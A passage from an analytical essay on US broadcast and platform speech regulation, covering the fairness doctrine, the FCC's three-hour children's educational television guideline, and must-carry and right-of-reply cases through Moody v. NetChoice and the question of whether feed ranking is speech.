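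The broadcasters warned that they would drop controversial subjects to avoid owing replies. White agreed that this would defeat the doctrine's purpose but called the danger "at best speculative", since the networks did not say they planned to do so. If experience showed that the doctrine reduced coverage, there would be "time enough to reconsider". The FCC could also use the first duty to make timid stations cover public issues.

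The broadcasters also argued that frequencies were no longer scarce. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that in the hundred largest television markets, all 264 commercial channels in the better VHF band were taken, though 84 of 297 in the newer UHF band were free. Justice White added that even if every newcomer could find a channel, established stations owed their audiences and network contracts partly to the government's having chosen them first.

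White's argument works better for Cook than for the doctrine as a whole. WGCB's duty to Cook was clear. Listeners' right to hear all sides is much vaguer, and because listeners could not define it themselves, in practice the FCC defined it for them. The Court did not decide whether officials could ban a programme or make the government's own view dominate the air.

### The campaigns behind the complaints

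In 1975 Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, published an account of Red Lion that the justices had not heard, which Hazlett and Sosa retell. The Democratic National Committee had organized demands for reply time against radio commentators who opposed the nuclear test ban treaty. It then did the same for the 1964 election. It handed out a kit on how to demand time and had conservative programmes monitored. Bill Ruder, an official in the Kennedy administration, said the strategy was to "challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until the cost made them stop.

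The party had also ordered 50,000 copies of Cook's book in advance so that a publisher would take it. Party staff were listening when Hargis spoke, and they alerted Cook and helped with the complaints.

The campaign produced 1,035 letters to stations and 1,678 hours of free airtime, which let listeners hear more of the other side than they otherwise would have. But a lawyer working for the party, himself a former FCC employee, explained in a confidential report that many small stations would find the programmes a burden and start dropping them. Cook's motives do not affect whether a reply was fair, but they do affect White's reasoning, because people were already using the doctrine to produce the effect that White called speculative.

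Republicans adopted the same tactic. After President Nixon made five televised speeches on Vietnam, CBS gave the Democrats time to respond. The Republican National Committee demanded time to answer that response, and the FCC ordered CBS to provide it. An appeals court reversed the order in 1971, saying the agency was acting "in the midst of a fierce political battle". Meanwhile the White House aide Charles Colson telephoned or visited the head of CBS about once a month, and once joked that they might settle for an "occasional fairness doctrine". In 1973 CBS stopped broadcasting analysis immediately after presidential speeches and did not resume for several months. Its chairman denied giving in to pressure.

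Samples and Matzko (2020), in *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest*, argue that power over political speech is more likely to serve elected officials than public debate. The fairness doctrine's record supports their claim that such power serves officials. Whether it served them more than it served public debate depends on how much debate the doctrine produced when nobody in government was directing it.

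### The Court narrows the ground

*CBS v. DNC* (1973) tested how far the listeners' right went. The Democratic National Committee and a group of business executives opposed to the Vietnam War wanted to buy airtime for their views, but broadcasters refused to sell time for opinion. The groups argued that if the public's right was paramount, stations could not shut out everyone who wanted to address the public.

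The Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a right to buy time would favour the rich and draw the FCC into daily decisions about who could speak. The doctrine entitled the public to hear about issues but left editorial decisions to stations. Justice William Douglas, who had taken no part in *Red Lion*, wrote separately that the doctrine "has no place in our First Amendment regime".

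The following year the Court struck down Florida's right-of-reply law for newspapers, partly because it thought editors would avoid controversy so they wouldn't have to print replies. It had been unwilling to assume the same about radio stations.

In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), the Court struck down, by five votes to four, a federal law that banned editorials on public stations receiving federal grants. It held that restrictions on broadcasters' speech must be narrowly tailored to a substantial government interest. Two footnotes mattered more for the fairness doctrine. In one, the Court acknowledged the argument that cable and satellite television had made the scarcity rationale obsolete, but said it would not revisit its approach without "some signal from Congress or the FCC". In the other, it said it would have to reconsider *Red Lion* if the FCC showed that the doctrine reduced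 speech.

The Court had in effect asked Mark Fowler, then the FCC's chairman, to report on whether the doctrine worked. Fowler was a committed opponent of it and had already co-written an article calling for broadcasting to be left to the market.

### The 1985 report and the repeal

The report came a year later, and its main argument was about incentives. A station could satisfy the first duty with very little coverage, and almost nobody had ever been caught failing it. The second duty applied to any controversial issue a station broadcast, even one too minor for the first duty to require. Every programme on a controversial issue beyond the minimum therefore brought a risk of complaints without improving the station's standing with the regulator.

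Defending against a complaint was expensive even for a station that won. KREM-TV in Spokane faced a complaint over its coverage of a bond issue for a world's fair. The FCC cleared the station after 20 months. By then it had spent at least $20,000 on lawyers, and its executives and news staff had spent 481 hours on the case. The city's three television stations together made about $494,000 in profit in 1972, so the legal bill was about an eighth of the average station's profit that year. NBC spent about $100,000 over four years defending an award-winning documentary on pensions.

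The FCC concluded that the doctrine no longer served the public interest and was probably unconstitutional, but did not repeal it because the 1959 clause might have made it law. In 1986, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Congress had not written the doctrine into the statute, which left the FCC free to repeal it. Congress then passed a bill to make the doctrine law. President Reagan vetoed the bill in June 1987 as contrary to the First Amendment, and its supporters lacked the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto.

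The FCC repealed the doctrine in a dispute over a nuclear power plant. WTVH, a television station in Syracuse, had run advertisements calling the plant a sound investment. The Syracuse Peace Council complained, and in 1984 the FCC ruled against the station. The station appealed, and the court told the FCC to answer the station's constitutional argument. In August 1987, the FCC declared in *Syracuse Peace Council* that the doctrine violated the First Amendment and harmed the public. The Pew Research Center summarizes the FCC's reasons as the growth of cable television and the fear that stations were avoiding important issues.

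The appeals court upheld the repeal in 1989, relying on the FCC's judgement about the public interest without deciding the constitutional question (Magarian, 2012). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Trouillard (2024) argues in *The Myth of Scarcity in the Broadcasting Sector* that the repeal was therefore a policy choice that a later government could reverse. Trouillard also bases the duty on the privilege of holding a licence rather than on scarcity, which is close to White's point about stations the government had chosen first.

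Supporters tried to bring the doctrine back. The Heritage Foundation's *The 'Fairness Doctrine'*, a record of a panel of talk show hosts, reports that President Clinton had promised to sign a bill restoring it, but Congress never passed one. The personal attack and political editorial rules lasted until 2000, when the appeals court ordered the FCC to drop them because the agency had never properly justified keeping them. The FCC deleted the doctrine's remaining text from its rules in August 2011.

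### Did it add coverage or suppress it?

Broadcasters gave the FCC dozens of examples of programmes they had dropped. A California station abandoned a series on religious cults after estimating the cost of a complaint. A Pennsylvania station cancelled one on the Jewish organization B'nai B'rith because it expected extremist groups to demand replies.

Defenders of the doctrine answered that these stations wanted it repealed, that some of the examples were anonymous or old, and that others came from stations that had misunderstood their duties. The FCC fairly replied that fear silences people even when it is mistaken. It was less convincing when it said that broadcasters who admitted to timidity were speaking against their own interest, since those admissions were their best way to get rid of the rule. In 1974 the FCC itself had seen "no credible evidence" of reduced coverage.

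The better evidence came from the doctrine's supporters. The Public Media Center, which helped campaign groups get airtime, described how a coalition supporting bottle deposits wrote to 500 California stations. The coalition demanded two free minutes for every minute the drinks industry bought, and urged stations to avoid the problem by selling the industry no time. Fewer than a third of the stations sold it any. Before a local vote on smoking, ten Miami stations refused tobacco industry advertisements after similar letters. The center reported this effect as a success and had no reason to exaggerate it.

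The center also described cases in which the doctrine added speech. An anti-nuclear group filed a complaint against the largest of several stations that had carried the industry's advertisements, and within days all of them were running the group's advertisements free. The largest gain of this kind began in 1967, when the FCC ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements had to broadcast the case against smoking. Cigarette consumption per adult fell by about 7% in three years. It began to rise again after January 1971, when Congress took cigarette advertisements off the air and the free replies lost their legal basis. Health warnings and taxes were also changing, so the decline can't be credited entirely to the replies, but they brought millions of viewers a message that no sponsor would have paid to spread as widely.

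So the same rule could lead a station to air both sides or neither. Once a station had sold time to one side, it owed the other a reply, but a station that anticipated this demand could refuse both.

WXUR, a station near Philadelphia owned by a fundamentalist seminary, does not fully fit either side's account. It broadcast right-wing commentary but also gave opponents airtime, and an FCC hearing examiner found it "almost inconceivable" that any station had aired more varied opinions. The FCC still refused to renew its licence in 1970, partly because guests with opposing views had to speak in a hostile setting. The courts upheld the refusal on other grounds. The 1985 report reasonably cited WXUR to show that the doctrine could force a station off the air even when it broadcast plenty of debate. The report also listed the segregationist station in Jackson among the broadcasters whose extreme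 opinions had put their licences in danger, although that station got into trouble for keeping its opponents off the air.

#### What happened to radio after 1987

Repeal offered a chance to measure how much speech the doctrine had suppressed, which anecdotes cannot establish. In *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, Hazlett and Sosa (1997) compared radio formats before and after repeal, tracking the share that were news, talk or public affairs from 1975 to 1995. Their data came from an industry yearbook that listed each station's main formats, meaning those it broadcast for more than 20 hours a week.

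On AM radio that share rose from 4.29% to 27.60%. Almost all of the rise, 20.89 percentage points, came after 1987. The share grew by about 0.2 points a year before repeal and about 2.6 points a year afterwards, a statistically significant change in trend. By contrast, the FCC's 1981 decision to drop its guidelines on how much non-entertainment programming radio stations should offer had little effect.

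AM radio was also changing for reasons other than the repeal. FM, which sounds better, had overtaken AM in listening by 1979, and the number of FM stations doubled between 1975 and 1995. Talk suited AM stations that were losing their music audiences because it did not depend on sound quality. Satellites made it cheap to send one programme to hundreds of stations, and toll-free numbers let listeners call in from anywhere. Rush Limbaugh's national show started in August 1988, a year after the repeal.

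The repeal also freed FM stations, but their informational share rose only from 4.64% to 7.39% over the whole 20 years. If the doctrine had been the main thing holding talk back, that share should have risen more. The comparison is imperfect because the yearbook changed how it reported FM formats, so Hazlett and Sosa confined their statistical tests to AM. They argue that repeal let AM stations exploit an advantage they already had. This seems the most plausible reading. It implies that repeal contributed to talk's growth, but nobody has been able to separate its effect from those of other causes.

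Format labels also don't show whether a station aired opposing views, which was the doctrine's purpose. In 2007 two groups critical of the industry, the Center for American Progress and Free Press, counted the weekday political talk on 257 stations belonging to the five largest commercial owners and classed 91% of it as conservative. Listeners had far more political radio than in 1987, but on most of these stations they heard one side. By then they could find the other side elsewhere.

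### Balance as a legal duty

A station can improve the balance of its coverage by cutting the larger side as well as by adding to the smaller. Suppose it has sold 60 minutes to supporters of a power plant and broadcast nothing from opponents. It can give the opponents 30 minutes free, but next time it can avoid the need for balance by turning the supporters away. The duty to cover issues was meant to prevent this, but enforcing it would have required officials to choose the issues, which the FCC had good reasons to avoid.

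The ratio was also hard to calculate. Before anyone could count minutes, they had to agree on the subject. NBC said its pensions documentary was about abuses in some plans. The FCC said it was about how private pensions performed in general and whether they needed regulation, which meant the network had to air opposing views. Someone also had to decide which views were important enough to count. The FCC required only "major" or "significant" ones, so the doctrine favoured opinions that were already well established.

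The personal attack rule avoided most of these problems. It specified the triggering event, the deadline and the remedy, and Cook could prove a violation with a tape of the broadcast and the station's refusal to give him time to reply. But this precision did not make stations more willing to air controversial speakers, because they could still avoid the rule by keeping people like Hargis off the air.

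A legislature that ordered social media feeds to be balanced would have to make the same decisions about subjects and viewpoints, with less evidence. Anyone in Syracuse could record everything WTVH broadcast, but every user's feed is different, and a person who complains about one feed has usually not seen any others.

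## Educational television for children

The fairness doctrine made officials decide which views deserved airtime. A duty to broadcast educational programmes for children looks simpler, because nobody has to weigh one viewpoint against another. Congress created such a duty in 1990, and in 1996 the FCC expressed it as a number of hours.

### A duty without a definition

Commercial stations had little financial reason to air educational programmes for children. The FCC's *Broadcast Services; Children's Television* (1996), the order that set the number, explains that advertisers pay for large audiences with money to spend. Children's audiences are small, and educational programmes draw even smaller ones because a programme that suits a four-year-old bores a ten-year-old. A station that gave up profitable airtime for such programmes would lose revenue to competitors that didn't.

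In the Children's Television Act of 1990, Congress told the FCC to consider how far a television station had "served the educational and informational needs of children" whenever the station applied to renew its licence. Some of the station's programmes had to be "specifically designed" for that purpose. Congress did not say how many, or what counted as educational, but it capped advertising in children's programmes at 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 minutes on weekdays. President George H. W. Bush supported the act's goals but had free speech objections, according to Britannica, and let it become law without signing it.

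The FCC's first rules, in April 1991, told stations to document their efforts but set no minimum amount, as Walsh (1991) reported. The rules' definition covered anything that furthered a child's "positive development" in any respect, including social and emotional, so almost any story with a moral could qualify.

Stations made full use of this. The Center for Media Education, a watchdog group in Washington, reviewed the renewal applications of 58 stations in eight states and found ordinary cartoons such as *The Jetsons* and *G.I. Joe* listed as educational (Education Week, 1992). *The Jetsons* was listed on the grounds that it taught children about life in the 21st century. In *Broadcasters’ License Renewal Claims Regarding Children’s Educational Programming*, Kunkel and Canepa examined 48 stations that applied for renewal in 1992. On average, the stations claimed about three and a half hours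 a week of programmes specifically designed to educate children, but many were of questionable educational value. Education Week (1995) reported much the same complaints three years later, giving *America's Funniest Home Videos* as an example.

In 1992, stations claimed to air more educational programming, on average, than the minimum the FCC later set. A minimum alone would therefore have changed very little, since most stations could have met it with cartoons.

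### Three hours a week

The Clinton administration wanted stations to air at least three hours of educational children's programming a week. NTIA (1996), the telecommunications office of the Commerce Department, argued that a numerical minimum would give stations clear guidance, make enforcement easier and hold competitors to the same standard. The FCC had refused to set a minimum in 1991 because it thought doing so would intrude on stations' discretion. In August 1996 it voted four to none to adopt one.

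The result was a guideline for processing licence renewals, like the percentages of the 1970s. FCC staff could approve the children's part of an application if the station had averaged three hours of "core programming" a week over six months. A station that fell slightly short could make up the difference with specials and short segments. Any other station had to convince the commissioners that it had served children in some other way. If it failed, they could demand a plan for improvement, fine the station or, in an extreme case, hold a hearing on its licence.

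To count as core programming, a show had to:

- have educating and informing children aged 16 and under as a significant purpose;
- air between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m.;
- be on the schedule every week;
- last at least 30 minutes;
- have a written educational objective and a target age group in the station's report;
- carry a label on air and in the listings sent to programme guides.

The time limits closed a loophole. Stations had been showing about a fifth of their educational programmes before 7 a.m., when fewer children were watching. On weekdays, 1.3 million American children were watching television at 6 a.m., compared with 5.1 million at 7 a.m.

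Anyone with a programme guide and the station's reports can check every item on the list except the first, the only one that concerns whether the show teaches anything. For that item, the FCC said it would "ordinarily rely on the good faith judgment of broadcasters" and review programmes itself only as a last resort. It expected parents, helped by the labels and reports, to do most of the monitoring. It also declined to require stations to consult experts in education. These choices kept officials out of decisions about content, but left the act's purpose to be carried out by companies that, by the FCC's own account, lost money by pursuing it.

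### What filled the hours

In January 2001 the FCC reported that stations were meeting the target, according to its page of *Staff Reports on Children's Educational Television*. How much educational programming they had added is uncertain. The Cato Institute's *Regulation in Newspeak*, an attack on the guideline, cites studies suggesting that most broadcasters already aired at least three hours of qualifying programmes. The FCC admitted that the studies disagreed about the total, but it was confident that some stations broadcast very little. The guideline probably raised the amount at those stations and moved programmes into hours when more children were awake.

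Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center began scoring the quality of the labelled shows in the 1997–98 season, the first under the guideline. Their criteria included whether a lesson was clear, whether it ran through the story and whether children could apply it to their own lives. In the early seasons most shows had some educational value, but roughly a fifth to a quarter had very little.

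In 2008 Barbara Wilson, Dale Kunkel and Kristin Drogos did a similar study for the advocacy group Children Now, scoring episodes of shows that a sample of commercial stations claimed as educational. Only one in eight met their standard for high quality, according to the press release *New study shows reduction in high quality educational programming for children* (2008). Just under a quarter were minimally educational, and the rest fell in between. If every show got equal airtime, a station's three weekly hours contained about 22 minutes of high-quality teaching. Most lessons were social, such as how to be a good friend, and relatively few were academic.

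The researchers set a demanding standard, so a show in the middle group may still teach something. They scored programmes and did not test children, so the study can't show how much children learned. Wilson told the University of Illinois News Bureau that plenty of other children's television was far worse, but that parents should be able to trust the label. She also asked why the better shows were mostly on PBS, the public broadcaster.

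The rule helps explain the quality of the shows. A station gets 30 minutes of credit for a half-hour show whether it pays for researchers, good writers and trials with children or buys the cheapest series that qualifies. A company that sees the duty as a cost will therefore look for the lowest price per qualifying hour. The rule uses hours as a proxy for learning, much as a feed uses predicted clicks as a proxy for value.

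The age limits gave companies another way to save money. Core programming could be for anyone up to 16, but the FCC applied the advertising cap only to shows for children of 12 and under. A show for 13- to 16-year-olds therefore counted towards the three hours and could carry more advertisements. During the 2010s ABC, CBS, NBC and the CW filled their Saturday mornings with live-action series about animals, travel and inventions, officially for teenagers up to 16. Younger children, who had been the main concern in 1990, got almost nothing from these blocks. This broke no rule, because the FCC had declined to make stations serve any particular age group.

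### Univision's telenovelas

The most expensive dispute over the guideline concerned *Cómplices al Rescate* ("Friends to the Rescue"), a soap opera about 11-year-old twin girls on the Spanish-language network Univision. Univision said the show taught children that "happiness is not found in popularity and money" but in friendship and love, as quoted by NYU Journalism. In 2005 the United Church of Christ, which had fought the segregationist station in Jackson, asked the FCC not to renew the licence of Univision's Cleveland station. The church's expert said any educational content was "at best" incidental, according to Education Week's *Federal File* (2007). A Hispanic media group filed a similar petition against Univision's San Francisco station over two more telenovelas.

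FCC staff then read the reports from all of Univision's stations and found that 24 had relied on telenovelas for most or all of their three weekly hours for 116 weeks (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2007). In the last nine months of that period, the stations also showed *Ultrachamos*, a genuine children's programme, for an hour a week, which left 309 doubtful hours per station. The stations had named the telenovelas in every report, but staff investigated only after outsiders complained.

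Univision agreed to pay the Treasury $24 million, or about $3,200 for each hour in question. Commissioner Michael Copps called it by far the largest fine in the FCC's history, though the settlement describes it as a "voluntary contribution". Univision needed the FCC to approve its $13.7 billion sale to a group of investors, and the FCC did so in the same order. Like Skydance when it made promises about CBS News, Univision had good reason to accept terms that it might otherwise have fought.

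It also promised that a committee of outside educators would advise on each show and that staff would review every episode before broadcast. These commitments went well beyond what the FCC had been willing to require of all stations in 1996, and they addressed the part of the definition that no one can check from a programme guide. But because the parties settled, the FCC never had to rule on whether the telenovelas had a significant educational purpose, so other stations learned that a soap opera was risky but not what the FCC would accept.

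Other complaints also concerned the definition. Next TV's *D.C. TV Licenses Challenged* describes a petition in which two groups argued that two Washington stations met the guideline only by counting shows such as *Stargate Infinity*, a science fiction cartoon.

### The 2019 relaxation

In July 2019 the FCC loosened the guideline, after lobbying by CBS, Fox and NBC's owner. Stations may now start children's programming at 6 a.m. Of the 156 hours they must air each year, up to 52 can be specials or short segments. They can also show up to 13 hours a quarter, an average of one hour a week, on a secondary digital channel. Critics objected that the changes would undermine the goal of making three hours a week available (Fortune, 2019). Ajit Pai, then the FCC's chairman, called the changes "long overdue".

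Pai reasonably argued that children had many more places to find educational programmes than in 1996, including cable channels and streaming services. But the FCC relaxed the parts of the rule that had worked best, the requirements on broadcast times and channels, which are easy to check and affect how many children see a show. It left the weak part unchanged, so stations still judged for themselves what was educational.

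### Why the duty escaped a court test

No court has ruled on whether the three-hour guideline is constitutional. Kidscreen's *FCC agrees to three-hour rule* (1996) describes the White House meeting in July 1996 where broadcasters helped write it. At the time, they were also hoping the government would give them extra channels for digital television for free. Complying cost little, and a station that wanted to sue would probably have had to miss the guideline first and risk its licence. Univision, the company with the most at stake, gave up its right to challenge the settlement.

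The FCC defended the guideline mainly as part of the licensing bargain. It quoted *Red Lion*, in which the Supreme Court said that licensees must give "suitable time and attention to matters of great public concern". The FCC's chairman at the time, Hundt (1996), wanted to remove most commercial regulation of broadcasters and concentrate on the services that the market would not supply. On this view, three hours a week is a modest obligation in return for the use of a frequency.

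Philip Napoli, a scholar of media policy, would extend the bargain to social media. In *It's time to bring the public interest standard to digital platforms*, published in The Hill, he argues that platforms should have duties as public trustees to the users who give them huge amounts of personal data. The comparison is imperfect because the data come from users, and the government has granted the platforms nothing that it could attach conditions to.

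The FCC's other ground was child protection, which came from *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978). In October 1973, the New York radio station WBAI played a routine by the comedian George Carlin about words one can't say on the air. A man who heard it while driving with his teenage son complained, and the FCC found that the station had broken the law against indecent broadcasts. The New Atlantis' *How to Fix Social Media* recounts that an appeals court reversed the FCC's decision, but the Supreme Court sided with the agency, five to four. Justice John Paul Stevens relied on broadcasting's "uniquely pervasive presence" in American life, including in the home, and on how easily children could hear it.

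The FCC argued from this that if it could keep indecent material off the air for 16 hours a day, it could ask for less than half an hour a day of something beneficial. But *Pacifica* let the government keep some speech away from children at certain hours, which helps parents who don't want their children to hear it. Deciding what children ought to hear and making a private company supply it is a different kind of power, which the ruling did not grant. Officials still invoke television's effect on children. In April 2026 the FCC (2026) quoted very similar words from a 1996 statute when it asked for comments on television ratings.

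The Cato Institute argues that the guideline forces stations to transmit government-approved speech and goes beyond the act. A congressional committee had written that it did not intend the FCC to read the act as "requiring or mandating a quantification standard". The FCC replied that this sentence left it free to choose a number, which is a fair reading. Cato also argues that if educational programmes can't attract an audience, forcing stations to show them won't create one. This argument is less persuasive, because an audience can be too small or too poor to interest advertisers and still include many children.

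The free speech objection is stronger. The duty is content-based, like the equal time rule, because someone has to decide which shows are educational, although the FCC stressed that a show on any topic, from any viewpoint, could count. The FCC left most of these decisions to stations' good faith, which made the guideline easier to defend in court but also let the weak shows through. Checking quality more closely would have required officials to make more judgements about content, which would have increased the constitutional risk.

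While *Red Lion* stands, lower courts would probably uphold the guideline, but the Supreme Court might not. In 2009 Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Red Lion* and *Pacifica* had been unconvincing from the start. Under strict scrutiny the government could show a compelling interest in educating children, but it would also have to explain why it could not pay for the programmes instead. Congress had tried that on a small scale in the same act, which set up an endowment for children's educational television and authorized $6 million for its first two years.

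## Carriage duties for newspapers, cable and social media

The fairness doctrine and the three-hour guideline both depended on the broadcast licence. Newspapers and social media platforms need no licence, and cable companies do not use the airwaves, so a government needs a different justification for ordering them to carry other people's speech. The Supreme Court rejected such a duty for newspapers in 1974 and upheld one for cable in 1997. In 2024 it did not decide whether two state laws on social media were constitutional, but it gave strong reasons for treating platforms' main feeds more like newspapers.

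### A right of reply in print

In 1972 the *Miami Herald* published two editorials against Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the Florida House of Representatives. Tornillo demanded space to reply. A 1913 Florida law required any newspaper that attacked a candidate's character or record to print the candidate's reply free, as prominently as the attack and at up to the same length. Refusing was a crime. Like the FCC's personal attack rule, the law was precise, and anyone with a copy of the paper could check whether the editor had obeyed it.

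Tornillo's lawyer, Jerome Barron, was a law professor who had argued since 1967 that the public needed a right of access to the press. Most cities had only one daily newspaper, and almost nobody could afford to start another. Chief Justice Warren Burger set out this argument over six pages, with some sympathy. But the Court unanimously struck down the law, as the Free Speech Center's *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* recounts.

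Burger gave two reasons. First, printing a reply costs money and takes up space, so editors might avoid covering controversial candidates. Second, even if a reply cost nothing, the law would interfere with the editor's job of choosing what goes into the paper. The second reason is stronger because no evidence about costs or coverage could rebut it.

The opinion never mentioned *Red Lion*, in which the Court had upheld almost the same duty for radio five years earlier. Many American cities had more television stations than daily newspapers in 1974, so the number of outlets can't explain why the Court treated them differently. The remaining explanation is that the government had chosen who could broadcast but not who could publish.

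### Cable and the bottleneck

A cable company chooses channels much as an editor chooses articles, but it also owns the wire that brings those channels into the home. By 1992 about 60% of American households subscribed to cable. Congress feared that cable companies would drop local broadcast stations, which competed with cable channels for viewers and advertising. If enough stations then failed, households that relied on an antenna would lose free television. A 1992 act therefore required most cable systems to set aside up to a third of their channels for local commercial stations, with a separate rule for public stations.

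The cable companies sued. In the first *Turner* decision, in 1994, the Supreme Court agreed that they exercised editorial discretion in choosing channels. It also refused to apply *Red Lion*, because signals in a cable don't interfere with one another as broadcasts do. But the government had an argument that Florida had lacked. A newspaper with a local monopoly can refuse to print an article, but it can't stop its readers from buying another publication. A cable company controlled a bottleneck, the only route by which most of its subscribers received television, so it could silence a station with a "flick of the switch".

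The Court also held, by five votes to four, that the rules were content-neutral, because a station qualified by broadcasting over the air in the area, whatever it showed. The majority therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which required the government to show an important purpose and a limited burden on speech. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, noted that Congress had praised local news and educational programmes when it passed the act, and thought the rules favoured them.

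Four of the justices thought there was too little evidence to decide whether it had, so the case went back for another 18 months of fact-finding. It returned in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1997). By then the government could show both a problem and a modest burden:

- In a 1988 FCC survey, 280 of the 912 stations that replied said that cable systems had dropped them or refused to carry them.
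- Only about 1% of communities had more than one cable system.
- Of the country's 11,628 cable systems, 94.5% had complied without dropping any programming, and the others had dropped an average of 1.22 channels or services.

That comes to about 780 services dropped nationwide, while local stations had gained roughly 5,900 places on cable systems. So the duty changed what subscribers received and displaced fairly little other programming.

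The Court upheld the rules, again by five to four. O'Connor objected that the government had not shown that the stations at risk of being dropped were in danger of closing. The majority asked only whether Congress had drawn reasonable conclusions from substantial evidence. A legislature can therefore base a content-neutral rule on a prediction of harm, although *Turner* went to the Supreme Court twice and required a great deal of data.

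### The internet is not broadcasting

Three months later, in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court considered a law that made it a crime to send indecent material to minors over the internet, or to display patently offensive material where they could see it. The government relied on *Pacifica*, the decision about George Carlin's radio routine. Justice Stevens, who had written *Pacifica*, wrote for the Court that its reasoning did not fit the internet. Officials had never licensed online speakers, users seldom came across indecent material by accident, and anyone with a phone line could publish to the world. The Court struck down the restrictions on indecent speech and gave the internet the same protection as print.

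Kosseff (2024) sees the later social media ruling as a continuation of this hands-off approach. About 40 million people used the internet when the Court decided *Reno*, and none had a feed like today's. Stevens was right that the internet had plenty of room for speakers, but readers' attention is scarce, and recommender systems now determine how much of it each speaker gets. Attention is just as scarce for newspapers, though, and the Court has never let the government ration it there, which weakens any attempt to revive the scarcity argument for social media.

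### The Florida and Texas laws

In January 2021, the largest platforms suspended Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. Later that year, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how platforms could moderate posts and users. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) describes both laws.

Florida's law covers platforms with over $100 million in annual revenue or 100 million monthly users. It prohibits them from banning political candidates, demoting posts by or about candidates, or removing or demoting a "journalistic enterprise" because of what it publishes. Platforms must apply their standards "in a consistent manner". According to FlaglerLive, the law also lets users opt out of a platform's ranking and see posts in chronological order.

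Texas chose a broader rule for platforms with over 50 million monthly users in the United States. They may not "censor" posts because of their viewpoint, which includes demoting posts as well as removing them. A platform could still ban a whole subject. The state's lawyer told the Court that a platform could remove every post about Al-Qaeda, but not only the favourable ones. Both states also required platforms to explain removals to the affected users.

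Apart from Florida's opt-out, these laws have little to do with what a feed maximizes. For example, a third invented post scores 0.90 on predicted likes and comments, ahead of post A at 0.65 and post B at 0.23. The platform considers it racist and halves its score to 0.45, which puts it behind A. Texas law forbids the halving because it depends on viewpoint, so the post returns to the top. But the law allows the weight of 15 on comments. It would make a feed follow predicted engagement more closely, because it removes one of the main adjustments that can override those predictions.

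NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), trade groups whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws on their face. Trial judges blocked the laws before they took effect. The federal appeals court for Florida kept most of that state's law blocked, holding that platforms exercise editorial discretion. The appeals court for Texas held that removing posts was not speech, and that even if it were, Texas could regulate it to protect a diversity of ideas. According to NetChoice's timeline, courts blocked the Texas law three times and lifted the block twice within ten months while that case was going on.

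### What *Moody* decided

#### The facial challenge

All nine justices agreed to set aside both appeals court rulings and send the cases back. The lawyers had argued mostly about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, as though those were all the laws covered. At the hearing, justices asked about direct messages, Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy, payments on Venmo and rides on Uber, but nobody could say for certain which of these the laws covered.

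Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that a judge hearing a facial challenge must identify everything the law regulates, decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and weigh those against the constitutional ones. Forwarding a private message probably involves much less editorial choice than arranging a feed, so a state might be free to regulate messages but not feeds.

Kagan did not explain how to do the weighing. Facebook's feed is one product with billions of users, and a law might also cover fifty small services that express nothing. A judge who counts services could reach the opposite result from one who counts users. Kagan allowed for either, and suggested that the feeds might deserve most of the weight because the laws mainly regulate them.

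#### Feeds as compilations

The Court could have stopped there, but Kagan continued because the appeals court for Texas would otherwise have repeated what the majority saw as serious errors about the First Amendment. She started with cases in which a government had ordered someone to make room for another speaker. The *Miami Herald* did not have to print Tornillo's reply. A California utility did not have to put a consumer group's newsletter in its billing envelopes, and the organizers of a Boston parade did not have to admit a gay and lesbian group. But a shopping centre had to let people hand out leaflets, and law schools had to admit military recruiters.

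On Kagan's reading, a duty to carry someone else's speech raises a First Amendment problem only if it would alter something the company itself is expressing. The shopping centre and the schools' recruiting services were not expressing anything. Choosing and arranging the parts of a newspaper or a parade is speech, even if other people made every part.

Kagan concluded that the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube are compilations too, at least on the evidence so far. Both companies publish standards on subjects such as hate speech and false medical claims, and use them to remove, demote or label posts. In one quarter of 2021, Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from its feed. Texas argued that the platforms carry nearly everything, but the Boston parade had also accepted almost everyone, and the Court still protected its few exclusions. Kagan also rejected the argument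 that the platforms lose protection because nobody would mistake a user's post for their own opinion. The Court had protected the *Miami Herald* even though nobody would have thought it agreed with Tornillo's reply.

#### Balance is not a valid interest

Kagan didn't decide between strict and intermediate scrutiny, because Texas's law would fail either. The state wanted to correct what it saw as a bias against conservatives. Kagan wrote that judging whether private speech is properly balanced is "no job for government". A state may want the public to hear many views, and can enforce competition law for that purpose, but it "cannot prohibit speech to improve or better balance the speech market".

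The FCC pursued this aim through the fairness doctrine for 38 years. The majority did not discuss *Red Lion*, which still covers broadcasters. A general duty of balance for feeds now looks hopeless, so a legislature that wants to regulate ranking needs some other purpose. Kagan wrote that many interests could qualify, and mentioned in passing that nobody had ever worried about how newspaper opinion pages affected teenagers' mental health.

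Texas cited *Turner* as a case in which the Court let the government add voices. Kagan answered in a footnote that the rules in *Turner* were meant to save local broadcasting, regardless of what the stations broadcast. This simplifies the case slightly. One of the interests the Court accepted in 1997 was spreading information "from a multiplicity of sources", and Justice Stephen Breyer, whose vote decided the case, relied on that interest and rejected the fair-competition argument. Kagan's distinction still holds, because a station got its channel whether it was liberal or conservative, while the Texas law applies only when a platform objects to a post's viewpoint.

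#### Footnote 5

In another footnote, Kagan wrote that the Court was not dealing with "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", without regard to independent content standards. This is the most important sentence for laws about objectives. Facebook and YouTube were different because they judge posts by standards that don't depend on who is looking.

In the example above, *Moody* protects the decision to halve the third post's score. It leaves open whether the scores of 0.90, 0.65 and 0.23 are anyone's speech. One argument that they are is that an engineer chose to give comments a weight of 15, and this choice affects what billions of people read. But the engineer may have had no opinion about any post and simply wanted people to stay longer. If such a ranking is not speech, a legislature could forbid the weight of 15 without passing any First Amendment test. Judges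 have since had to consider the footnote in disputes over California's feed law.

### The separate opinions

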